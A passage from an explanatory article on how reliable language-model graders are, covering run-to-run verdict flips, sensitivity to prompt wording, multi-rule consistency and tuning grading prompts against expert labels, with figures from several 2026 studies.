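| Typical error in the pass rate, in percentage points | 500 documents, 1 run | 500 documents, 10 runs | 5,000 documents, 1 run |
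|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Choice of documents | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Run-to-run variation | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All three combined | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

The last two columns both require 5,000 verdicts, but new documents reduce the error more than repeated runs do. Neither reduces the bias.

The choice of documents can affect a general conclusion, though it doesn't matter to a teacher who only wants to grade the essays in front of her. Rerunning the same documents cannot reveal this effect. Wang gives the example of two models that correctly answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions. Even if both would repeat every answer exactly, the second model is not reliably better, because a score on 100 such questions has a standard deviation of 5.

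A grader's bias does less harm when a team compares two systems, provided it affects both equally. Suppose system A answers 70% of tasks correctly and system B 72%. If the grader fails every wrong answer but passes 95% of A's correct answers and only 92% of B's, the pass rates are 66.5% and 66.2%, and the better system appears slightly worse. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* describes the noise from a finite set of tasks as centred on zero, so it shrinks as the set grows. A difference in how the grader treats the two systems doesn't average out, so adding tasks would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

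### What repetition does to a single verdict

Taking a majority vote over several runs of a grader pushes each verdict towards the one the grader gives most often. This corrects occasional mistakes but makes frequent ones more consistent. If a grader misjudges a document in 30% of runs, a majority vote of 11 runs is wrong only 8% of the time, but if it misjudges the document in 70% of runs, the vote is wrong 92% of the time.

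Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much error remains. They had two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, write 128 solutions to each of a set of maths, coding and puzzle problems and then score their own solutions. Take one correct and one incorrect solution, and let p be the probability that the incorrect one scores at least as high. This error splits into two parts:

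p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If p is 0.9, the model makes the same mistake almost every time, and the squared bias accounts for 0.81 of the 0.90. If p is 0.1, it accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.10.

As the models spent more computation on repeated scoring, the variance generally kept falling, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate this trend and estimate that bias would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the ranking error. Both models are fairly small and were judging their own work, so the share may differ for a stronger grader reading other people's texts.

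Runs of the same grader also share errors, so 11 runs should not be treated as 11 independent experts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared the actual accuracy of votes by copies of the same model with predictions that assumed independent errors. Those predictions were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one collection of documents and 9.3 on another. Predictions that allowed for shared errors were off by less than one point.

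### Yorke's 17 runs

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tracked the average and the individual outcomes in the same experiment. For each of 500 difficult coding and maths prompts from the Arena-Hard v2.0 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared answers from two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. The answers never changed, and the grader was a pinned version run at temperature zero.

GPT-4.1 graded each pair of answers in both orders, each time choosing one of five verdicts that ranged from one answer being significantly better to the other being significantly better. Yorke converted the verdicts to numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. A positive result counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. The overall score is the average over all prompts, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, where 50 means the two models are even.

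The instructions varied in three ways. The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own, which cover qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and concision, or a set that put accuracy first. The grader either reasoned before its verdict or returned only the verdict. The prompt either included or left out a sentence describing the task as coding assistance. Yorke ran each of the eight resulting setups twice, and the default a third time, all on one day.

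The three default runs scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Each pair of runs gave different outcomes on an average of 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first and second runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, so nearly all of them cancelled out. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other.

The changes were concentrated in close calls. When the two answers had come out exactly even in a separate run, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when one had clearly won.

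| Setup | Average score | Ties | Outcomes that change on an unchanged rerun | Outcomes that differ from the default setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | 18.5% | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description added | 53.9 | 18.2% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 21.1% | 19.3% | 26.9% |
| Verdict only | 49.4 | 43.5% | 5.6% | 41.6% |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | 49.5 | 52.7% | 2.0% | 46.6% |

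The other three setups add the coding description to the last three rows, and their results were similar.

Yorke separated the effect of new instructions from ordinary flips by taking the share of outcomes that differed between the two setups and subtracting their average rerun flip rate. For the accuracy-first criteria, 26.9% minus the average of 21.2% and 19.3% leaves about 6.7 percentage points. The new criteria therefore changed the outcome on roughly one prompt in 15 beyond what rerunning would have changed, while the average score moved by only half a point. A stable average could also hide the effect of switching graders. In an earlier set of single runs, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by 0.2 points and changed 38.3% of the outcomes.

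Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results, or 26.4%, kept the same outcome in all 17 runs.

The setups that asked only for the verdict were much more repeatable but produced far more ties. The plain verdict-only setup changed the default's verdict to a tie on 31.4% of prompts and reversed the winner on 4.0%. A grader that called every pair a tie would be perfectly repeatable but useless, so choosing instructions by repeatability alone may produce a grader that makes fewer distinctions. Some of the extra ties may have been right, though. Yorke checked three prompts that both models had answered correctly, and the grader had still named winners, which changed between setups. The verdict-only instructions also left out other steps, such as writing a reference answer first, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

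One programming prompt included three worked examples, so Yorke could test both programs on them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, and o3-mini's passed all three. The failing program won decisively in a default run in May, but a repeat in August reversed the verdict.

The 21.2% is probably high for a grader of this kind. Yorke chose two models known to be nearly even, which produces many close calls. Each outcome also combines two verdicts, either of which can change, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025.

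### Ten reruns of a leaderboard

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested how far flips disturb a ranking of ten AI models. The graders were Gemini 2.5 Pro (the main one), Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared each model's answer with a fixed reference answer on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v0.1 and the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, though Sonnet 4.6 did not complete AlpacaEval 2. Ayyagari ran the graders ten times at temperature zero on the same stored answers.

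The flip rate, here the chance that two runs disagree about a comparison, ranged from 0.13% for Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had flip rates of 4.9% and 5.3%. On Arena-Hard, 87.5% of its comparisons came out the same way in all ten runs, and on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. All these rates may be too low, because Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud service from returning stored verdicts.

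Each grader's first-place model stayed the same in every run, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept the same models in both its top three and its top five. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Haiku 4.5 hardly ever changed a verdict, but its top five still differed in at least 36% of the pairs, because the fifth and sixth models were so close that a few changed verdicts could swap them.

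Ayyagari then asked how many of the nine pairs of neighbours in each ranking a reader could really tell apart. The method, called a bootstrap, imitates a new benchmark by drawing prompts at random from the old one, with some prompts appearing several times and others not at all. It picks one of the ten runs for each prompt and recalculates the ranking. After 20,000 repetitions, Ayyagari counted two neighbours as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead less than 95% of the time. Varying only the prompts, or only the runs, shows which of them causes the uncertainty. These are the results for Arena-Hard:

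| Grader | Flip rate | Indistinguishable neighbours, varying only the prompts | Varying only the runs | Varying both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

On AlpacaEval 2, which has more prompts, between 2 and 4 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models were indistinguishable. The main cause on both benchmarks was the limited number of prompts. Even a grader that never changed a verdict would have left almost as many pairs indistinguishable, so the remedy is a larger benchmark. The counts also depend on which ten models were compared, because models with more similar abilities would produce more near ties.

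Wang found the opposite in most benchmarks, with run-to-run noise larger than the noise from the choice of questions. The two results are compatible because Wang measured the variation when models answer the same question again, whereas Ayyagari kept the answers fixed and repeated only the grading. Repeating runs therefore removes more noise when a team generates new answers each time.

Changing the grader altered the conclusions more than rerunning the same grader did. Ayyagari wrote down 15 expected results, such as Claude Opus 4.5 beating Claude Haiku 4.5, based mostly on how companies position their models and on public leaderboards. Twelve of them held in all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held in every run of every grader used to test them. Of the seven that failed, three failed because different graders preferred different models, and two because a single grader changed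 its ranking between runs. In the other two, every grader consistently preferred the model that Ayyagari had expected to lose, so the expectation may have been wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only grader that ranked itself above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. It may have favored its own writing, or it may have judged answers cut off by a length limit differently from the other graders. Ten identical reruns of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reveal this disagreement.

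### A benchmark for German public administration

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with scores instead of preferences. Their paper, *MÖVE*, compares 39 language models on German administrative tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions, and uses GPT-4o mini to grade some of the results from 0 to 1. To test the grader, they had it score 200 items per task ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed.

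The score of a single item typically varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If these changes are random, the average over 200 items should have a standard deviation of 0.05/√200, or about 0.0035, which gives a 95% confidence interval about 0.014 wide. The reported intervals were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide.

That is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to separate neighbours in the ranking. The summarisation scores of the 39 models run from 0.46 to 0.78, so the average gap between neighbours is 0.008. When Dalerci and colleagues also allowed for the limited number of documents, they could separate 18.4% of neighbouring pairs on summarisation and 5.3% on question answering. They recommend reading most of the rankings as broad tiers.

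Their test treats two models as different only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. Ayyagari warns that this rule produces too many ties, because all the models work on the same documents and a hard document lowers all their scores. A test on the differences between two models' scores would probably distinguish more of them.

Here too, switching graders changed scores more than rerunning the same grader did. Scores for a single item varied two to four times as much between GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 as between runs of GPT-4o mini.

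### Which uses tolerate flips

Flips do little harm when comparing two systems over hundreds of documents, as long as the gap between the systems is larger than the remaining error. Published gaps are often smaller than that. Anand calculated that the smallest difference a single grader can reliably detect is 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark. The median of 60 improvements claimed in published papers was 0.28 points. Anand's panel of graders included a deliberately weak one, which probably raises these limits. Leaderboard ranks are less stable, because several models may have almost the same score. Yorke's three default runs ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

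Errors that cancel out in an average still affect the pass or fail verdict on a single essay or grant proposal. Repeated runs can settle some of these cases, and a grader that returns a probability can show which cases need them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev estimated the probability that an answer met a criterion, with a cut-off at 0.5. Over five runs on one set of answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. Every change was on an answer with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so a team could send answers in that range to a person and accept the model's other verdicts.

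Lists of individual failures are also unreliable. Developers often compare a new version of a system with the old one by looking for prompts on which it does worse. Between Yorke's first two default runs, 49 outcomes got worse for GPT-4.1 mini, although neither its answers nor the instructions had changed. A developer could mistake those 49 changes for new faults.

Preference labels for training have a similar weakness. Developers use a grader's choices between pairs of answers to teach a model which kind of answer to prefer. Some random errors will average out over a large training set. But Yorke hypothesizes, without testing it, that when both answers are correct, labeling one as better may teach the model about presentation instead of quality. Leaving out pairs whose label changes when the grader is run again would remove many arbitrary labels, but not those that reflect a consistent bias.

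A safety gate can produce unstable decisions even when the average pass rate is stable. Suppose a company releases a system only if it passes all of 100 safety tests, and the grader has a 99% chance of passing each answer. The pass rate will stay close to 99% from run to run, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, but the system will clear the gate only 37% of the time. Rerunning failed tests until they pass would make dangerous answers more likely to pass, because one that the grader passes half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A company can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance and having a person read every answer that fails in any of them.

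## How the wording of the instructions changes the grades

Two teams with the same rubric would word a grader's instructions differently, and some verdicts would differ for that reason alone. This is called prompt sensitivity. More runs do not remove it, because they only show how much the verdicts vary under one wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* graded each comparison 50 times and found that switching between templates with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

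### Three kinds of change

A surface edit keeps the sentences but changes a detail, for example by adding a typo or a line break, or by replacing one verb with a synonym. A rewording makes the same request in different sentences, such as "Is the following statement accurate?" instead of "Is this statement factually correct?" A change of task alters what the grader has to do, for example by adding a criterion, replacing a five-point scale with a ten-point one, or asking for a verdict without reasons.

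Verdicts that change after a surface edit or a rewording are errors, because the documents and the question are the same as before. When the task itself changes, a changed verdict may be correct. Suppose a team adds "penalise unsupported claims" to its rubric and a fifth of the essays drop a grade. A perfect grader would also have lowered some of those grades, since unsupported claims didn't count under the old instructions. Because the two rubrics measure different things, it would be wrong to treat the changed grades as noise or to average the old and new ones, and agreement with experts under the old rubric is weak evidence of agreement under the new one. Several of Yorke's setups, such as the one that put accuracy first, changed the task in this way.

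Researchers disagree about how much a prompt can be reworded before it becomes a new task. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi and colleagues treat a prompt as the same instrument after surface edits, but as a new one if it is fully rephrased. JudgeSense, the largest study of rewording, treats rephrased instructions as equivalent and counts every changed verdict against the grader. This seems closer to what most users expect, but it works only if the two versions have the same meaning.

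### Surface edits and item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of a student from the difficulty of the exam questions. Choi and colleagues use it to separate the quality of a document from the effect of the prompt. Each document has a single hidden quality q, on a scale where the average document is at about 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. The probability that the grader gives it a score of k or higher is

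P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(q − b_k)))

Here b_k is the quality at which a document has a 50% chance of scoring at least k, and a is how sharply the scores separate better documents from worse ones. Each version of the prompt has its own a and thresholds b_k, but q is the same for all versions.

Suppose a document has a quality of 0.7 and the prompt has a = 2. If the threshold for a 4 is at 0.5, the document scores 4 or higher 60% of the time. If a typo in the prompt moves the threshold to 1.0, that falls to 35%. In the statistical model, this drop is an effect of the prompt, because the document's quality is unchanged.

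The study tested seven models at temperature zero with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos in five important words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. For each version, it grouped the documents by score and measured how much the hidden quality varied within the groups. It divided the standard deviation of these four figures by their mean to get C_V, which is zero if the variation within groups is the same for all four versions. The study treated values up to 0.10 as acceptable. It also required at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality to come from real differences between documents rather than estimation error.

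No model met both standards on every criterion. Of the 14 criteria for summaries, dialogues and chatbot answers, GPT-4o met both on six and Qwen3-30B on none. The paper reports that larger models were consistently more stable on text, but its figures include clear exceptions. On the coherence of chatbot answers, Qwen3-235B had a C_V of 0.78, compared with 0.21 for the much smaller Qwen3-30B. Each C_V summarises only four prompts, so chance may explain some of these differences.

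C_V also misses changes that shift every score equally. If a typo made the grader take exactly one point off every document, the groups would contain the same documents as before and C_V would be zero, even though many documents might now fall below the pass mark. A team that applies a pass mark should therefore also compare the average scores across the versions.

More detailed instructions usually made the grades more stable. When Choi and colleagues added full definitions of the five dialogue criteria, Llama 4 Maverick's average C_V fell from 0.25 to 0.16, and asking it to reason before scoring lowered the figure to 0.06. But with the same detailed definitions, asking GPT-4o-mini to reason first raised its average from 0.15 to 0.33.

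### Rewordings with the same meaning

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how fully rewording the instructions changed the grades on 880 items that people had already labelled. The graders had to decide whether a statement was correct, rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, pick the more relevant of two passages, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Each task had five short, differently worded instructions, and each item came with two of them.

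A program checked that the two instructions in a pair allowed the same answers, gave each answer the same meaning, named the same quality and were not near-copies. No person or model independently judged whether they asked the same question. This gap matters because the instructions in the first version of the benchmark, from April 2026, did not all ask the same question. One asked whether a text contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the others, and a grader that answered both kinds correctly counted as inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark. They print all 20 new instructions, and those for coherence are so similar that they are unlikely to differ in meaning. One asks the grader to rate the text's coherence, and another asks how coherent the text is.

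The study covered 25 models from eight developers, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and many smaller open models, but none from OpenAI. All except Opus 4.7 ran at temperature zero. Each model graded every item twice with each of the two instructions. The repeats show how often a model's verdict changes when the instruction stays the same. Subtracting that rate from how often the verdict changes between instructions gives the effect of the wording.

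| Task | Possible verdicts | Verdicts that changed with the wording (median model) | Average loss of agreement beyond the grader's own noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 24% | 18.1 points |
| Correctness of a statement | yes or no | 10% | 5.7 points |
| Better of two answers | A or B | 7–8% | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 6% | 3.4 points |

The last column leaves out results from models that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues regard a loss of less than 2 points as unimportant. They allowed for the fact that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, and could then establish a loss above 2 points only for coherence and correctness.

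Much of the effect on coherence comes from the scale. A small shift can cross any of four boundaries on a five-point scale, but only one on a yes-or-no question. Merging the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most ratings that changed moved by a single point. The smaller loss doesn't make a two-way verdict a better measurement, because the verdict may hide a shift, such as one from a confident yes to a hesitant yes.

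A grader can give the same scores every time an instruction is repeated and still be very sensitive to its wording. Llama 3.1 8B gave each summary the same coherence score as before when given the same instruction again, but it changed 33% of the scores when the instruction was reworded. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the newest models in the test, lost 6.2 points on coherence and less than 2 on each of the other tasks. Model size was a poor guide to stability, and among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the largest was not consistently the most stable.

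Subtracting the grader's own noise has a side effect that matters for graders with random sampling. Suppose a document passes with probability p under one wording and q under the other. The chance that two runs agree is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) across wordings, and on average 1 − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) within one wording. The difference between them is

loss of agreement = (p − q)²

If the rewording turns a certain pass into a certain fail, the loss is the full 100 points. If it lowers the chance of a pass from 90% to 60%, the loss is only 9 points, although the pass rate across many such documents would fall by 30 percentage points. A noisy grader can therefore look less sensitive to rewording than it is. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same summaries in batches inside agent software, its measured loss from rewording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though its verdicts had become less consistent,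 with its agreement with itself falling from 99.8% to 68.4%.

The instructions in JudgeSense contained only a brief request and the answer format, with no rubric. Choi and colleagues found that fuller definitions reduced the effect of surface edits, so a grader with a detailed rubric may well be steadier than those tested in JudgeSense. In *Rulers*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose locking the rubric so that it cannot vary between uses. This keeps grades within a project comparable, but they still depend on the wording the team locked. Averaging grades over several wordings, as Kishore's formula assumes, reduces that dependence.

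### Does rigid answer matching explain the effect?

Studies of language models taking tests have reported much larger effects of wording. In one study, cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, changing only the format moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. If a scoring program looks for "Answer: B" and a reworded question leads the model to write "The correct option is B", the program marks a correct answer as wrong. When they replaced such programs with a language-model grader, the standard deviation of one Gemma model's accuracy across prompts fell from 0.28 to 0.005. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the correlation between model rankings under different prompts rose from 0.40 to 0.87.

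*Flaw or Artifact?* conflicts with JudgeSense less than it appears to. It varied the questions put to the models being tested, whereas JudgeSense varied the grader's instructions. The 0.005 figure is also an average, which can stay stable while individual verdicts change in both directions. Finally, checking a response against a known answer leaves less room for interpretation than rating a summary's coherence.

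But rigid matching could also affect JudgeSense, which counts an unreadable answer as a changed verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that their strict reading of the answers rules this out, which is unconvincing because strict reading is what *Flaw or Artifact?* blames. On the relevance task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers to 32.7% of requests on one side of the comparison and 12.2% on the other, and Bellibatlu and colleagues themselves do not treat that result as evidence about wording. On coherence, where the study found its largest effect, no model had more than 0.8% unreadable answers. Rigid matching therefore cannot explain that effect, though it may account for part of the smaller ones.

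Two experiments would settle most of the remaining questions. In the first, people would read the graders' publicly stored answers to identify the verdicts, then count how many still change with the wording. They could also judge whether the instructions in each pair mean the same thing. The second would repeat the tests in *Flaw or Artifact?* with several wordings of the grader's own instructions and compare individual verdicts as well as averages. If the verdicts stayed the same, the sensitivity to wording found in JudgeSense would probably be limited to vaguer tasks such as rating coherence.

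### Changing the default score or the format

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied two changes that look minor but alter the task. Six models graded plans in which an AI agent lists the software tools it will call, with what inputs and in what order. Each model scored each plan at 0, 0.5 or 1 on four aspects, and a program also scored the plan by comparing it with a correct one. Agreement was 100% minus the average difference between the two sets of scores.

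The original instructions told graders that could not see the correct plan to give full marks by default. On the hardest requests, Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5. Agreement rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points for plans from the three strongest models, by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B, the weakest. A default of full marks does little harm when most plans are good, but it hides errors in bad ones, so testing both versions only on strong documents would have shown almost no difference.

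The second change replaced a free-form answer with a structured one that scored each aspect separately. These are the results for graders that could see the correct plan:

| Grader and source of the plans | Easy requests | Medium requests | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B grading Llama 3.3 70B | between +4.8 and +6.5 points at all three levels | | |
| QwQ-32B grading SmolLM3-3B | +3.9 | +2.4 | −0.8 |

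The format affected agreement more than changing the temperature, which moved it by at most 0.6 points, or switching QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off, which moved it by at most 0.3. But the format's benefit depended on the grader and the documents, and two pairings are too few to show when it helps.

### One rule or the whole rulebook

Adding criteria can change how a grader applies the ones it already had. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 conversations and a simplified version of OpenAI's 57 rules for its chatbots. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was shown only the rule against giving regulated advice, but when it was shown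 all 57 rules, it found none and wrote "I don't see major violations."

If breaking any one rule breaks the rulebook, a consistent grader satisfies

verdict on the rulebook = highest verdict on any single rule

where a violation counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. The models broke this equation in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57.

Part of this increase would occur even if the rulebook's length didn't affect how the grader reads it. Suppose a grader that sees one rule at a time wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time, independently for each rule. With two rules, it raises at least one false alarm in 2% of conversations, and with 57 rules in 44%. If the same grader read the whole rulebook correctly, it would disagree with its own rule-by-rule verdicts in almost half the conversations.

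A comparison of individual rules gives better evidence that the surrounding text matters. Liao and colleagues had the models give a verdict on each of the 57 rules in a single answer, then compared these verdicts with those given when each rule had its own request. Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change, nearly always towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on matters of style, such as being concise, but the models also became more lenient about rules that OpenAI ranks as most important, including one on preventing imminent harm. The models' overall verdicts almost always matched their own lists, so the change came from how they read the individual rules rather than from mistakes in combining the verdicts.

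The experiment doesn't establish which reading is right, because the conversations had no expert labels. Some lenient verdicts look plainly wrong. On the project's website, Liao and colleagues describe a chatbot that told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B called this a violation when given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but called it safe when given all 57 rules. On matters of style, the single-rule verdict may be the worse one, because a grader asked only whether an answer is concise may find fault too easily.

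Making the model go through the rules one by one in the same answer did not reliably reduce inconsistency. Inconsistency fell in Olmo-3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna but rose in Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the whole rulebook matched its earlier rule-by-rule verdicts, and inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole rulebook but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules. It became stricter when applying the whole rulebook, which is an improvement only where the original rule-by-rule verdicts were correct.

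Rewriting the rules also helped, without changing the model. An automated procedure searched for conversations where the rules were ambiguous and revised the rules to resolve the ambiguity. The two best revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations consistent, while making 4.0% inconsistent. Both added statements about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. Since such additions can change what the rules require, a person has to check that the new version still matches what the organisation intended.

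A simpler option for a team with a short rubric is to send each criterion as a separate request. Sunkavalli found that this made the five essay scores less dependent on one overall impression, and Liao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pan and colleagues in which separate requests gave better verdicts on whether texts met a rubric. Each document needs one request per criterion, so a rubric with 57 rules needs 57 requests. The criteria must also make sense on their own, because a grader given only "be concise" can't account for another rule that requires thoroughness.

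## Tuning a grading prompt against expert labels

Because the wording of the instructions changes the grades, a team can try several wordings and keep the one whose grades best match its experts' labels. This does not change the model. Tuning the prompt can correct faults in a grader, but it also makes the grader look more accurate than it is unless the team sets aside some labelled documents for a final test.

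### The procedure

Suppose a foundation wants a grader that passes or fails research proposals, and has 300 old proposals to work with.

1. Two experts label every proposal independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and then settle their differences. Their agreement before this discussion is the standard for judging the grader later.
2. The team splits the proposals at random into 150 for tuning and 150 for the held-out set. Nobody who works on the prompt reads the held-out proposals.
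3. Someone drafts a prompt and runs the grader on the tuning set, asking for reasons as well as verdicts.
4. The team reads every disagreement and looks for its cause. The grader may have misread a criterion, applied it too strictly or missed a fact. Sometimes the expert made the mistake.
5. The team revises the prompt and reruns the whole tuning set, because a change that repairs five verdicts can break six others. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the gains stop.
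6. The team freezes the model version, prompt, settings and scoring rule, and runs the grader once on the held-out set. This is the result to report.

If the team revises the prompt after seeing the held-out result, those 150 proposals become tuning data, and another fair test needs new labels.

### Criteria drift

Experts often don't know what they want before they start labelling, although the procedure assumes they do. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build checks for a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to discover those criteria through grading. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes criteria drift.

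Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an acceptable output to stay consistent with earlier grades.

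The problem persists with newer models. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 people who already used language-model graders at work, on tasks such as scoring essays and screening job applicants. These participants also discovered their criteria gradually, while reading scored records.

Criteria can drift because experts learn from the outputs they grade or because they lower their standards. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, a 2024 study of how experts write criteria, raises the question of how far such changes are genuine rather than responses to the particular outputs people happened to see. Adding a criterion for a fault nobody had thought of is usually an improvement, but relaxing a requirement from "all" to "most" because the model rarely meets it may only adapt the standard to the model.

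Either kind makes the labels unreliable if the team ignores it. Suppose an expert relaxes a criterion after labelling 40 of 100 documents, and 10 of those 40 failed only under the old standard. A grader that applies the new standard perfectly will disagree with those 10 labels, and whoever tunes the prompt will try to change verdicts that were right.

The remedy is to read a first batch of documents before writing the rubric (one of Shankar's participants suggested at least 20) and to relabel all earlier documents whenever the rubric changes. The team should then test the old and new prompts against the same final labels. Otherwise, an apparent improvement may come from the changed standard. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns of this problem with rubrics that keep changing. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, so a team has to decide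 when to freeze them.

### Automatic prompt search

Revising a prompt by hand is practical for a small task, but it leaves a poor record of what changed and why. A program can instead revise the prompt by showing a language model the grader's mistakes and asking for a better version. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) describes an early example of this method.

Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, used a simple version of this tuning on two collections of essays, ASAP and TOEFL11. In each round, the model graded 10 of 100 training essays and explained its scores. It then received the human scores and wrote a new rubric. The program tested this rubric on a validation set of 100 other essays and kept it only if agreement with the human scores rose. After ten rounds, they tested the best rubric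 on a separate set of 179 ASAP essays or 1,100 TOEFL11 essays.

The table gives weighted kappa on the test essays for three starting rubrics. The shortest contained only an instruction to rate the response from 1 to 6 on its content.

| Starting rubric | ASAP, before | ASAP, after | TOEFL11, before | TOEFL11, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official rubric for human markers | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
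| Simplified official rubric | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One sentence | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Tuning greatly improved graders that started out poor but made little difference to those that were already good. It improved agreement for four of the five models on ASAP but only two on TOEFL11. The tuned rubrics contained more explicit rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". The one-sentence rubric ended up at least as good as the official one, so the scored essays seem to have been more useful to the model than the official description.

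Experts' written comments can serve the same purpose as labels. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a program built rubrics from inline comments on documents. Revising these rubrics made them cover more of the experts' criteria in five of six subject areas, and agreement rose in four.

No prompt search method is best for every grader. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared five methods, alone and in combination, using people's 1-to-5 ratings of conversations between shoppers and a chatbot. Some methods rewrote the instructions or the rubric, and others searched for the best set of graded examples to include. Only two of the 23 configurations were efficient for both GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4, meaning that no other configuration was both cheaper and more accurate.

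Kleinkop and colleagues also changed the mix of conversations partway through, so that the typical human score shifted abruptly. In one series of tests with GPT-5.4-nano, a tuned rubric's average error was 58% below the untuned prompt's just before the shift and 12% above it just after. Further tuning brought the error back to 25% below. The program received human scores immediately after every conversation, which few real teams could arrange, so recovery would normally take longer. A tuned prompt therefore needs testing again when a team starts grading a new kind of document.

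### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

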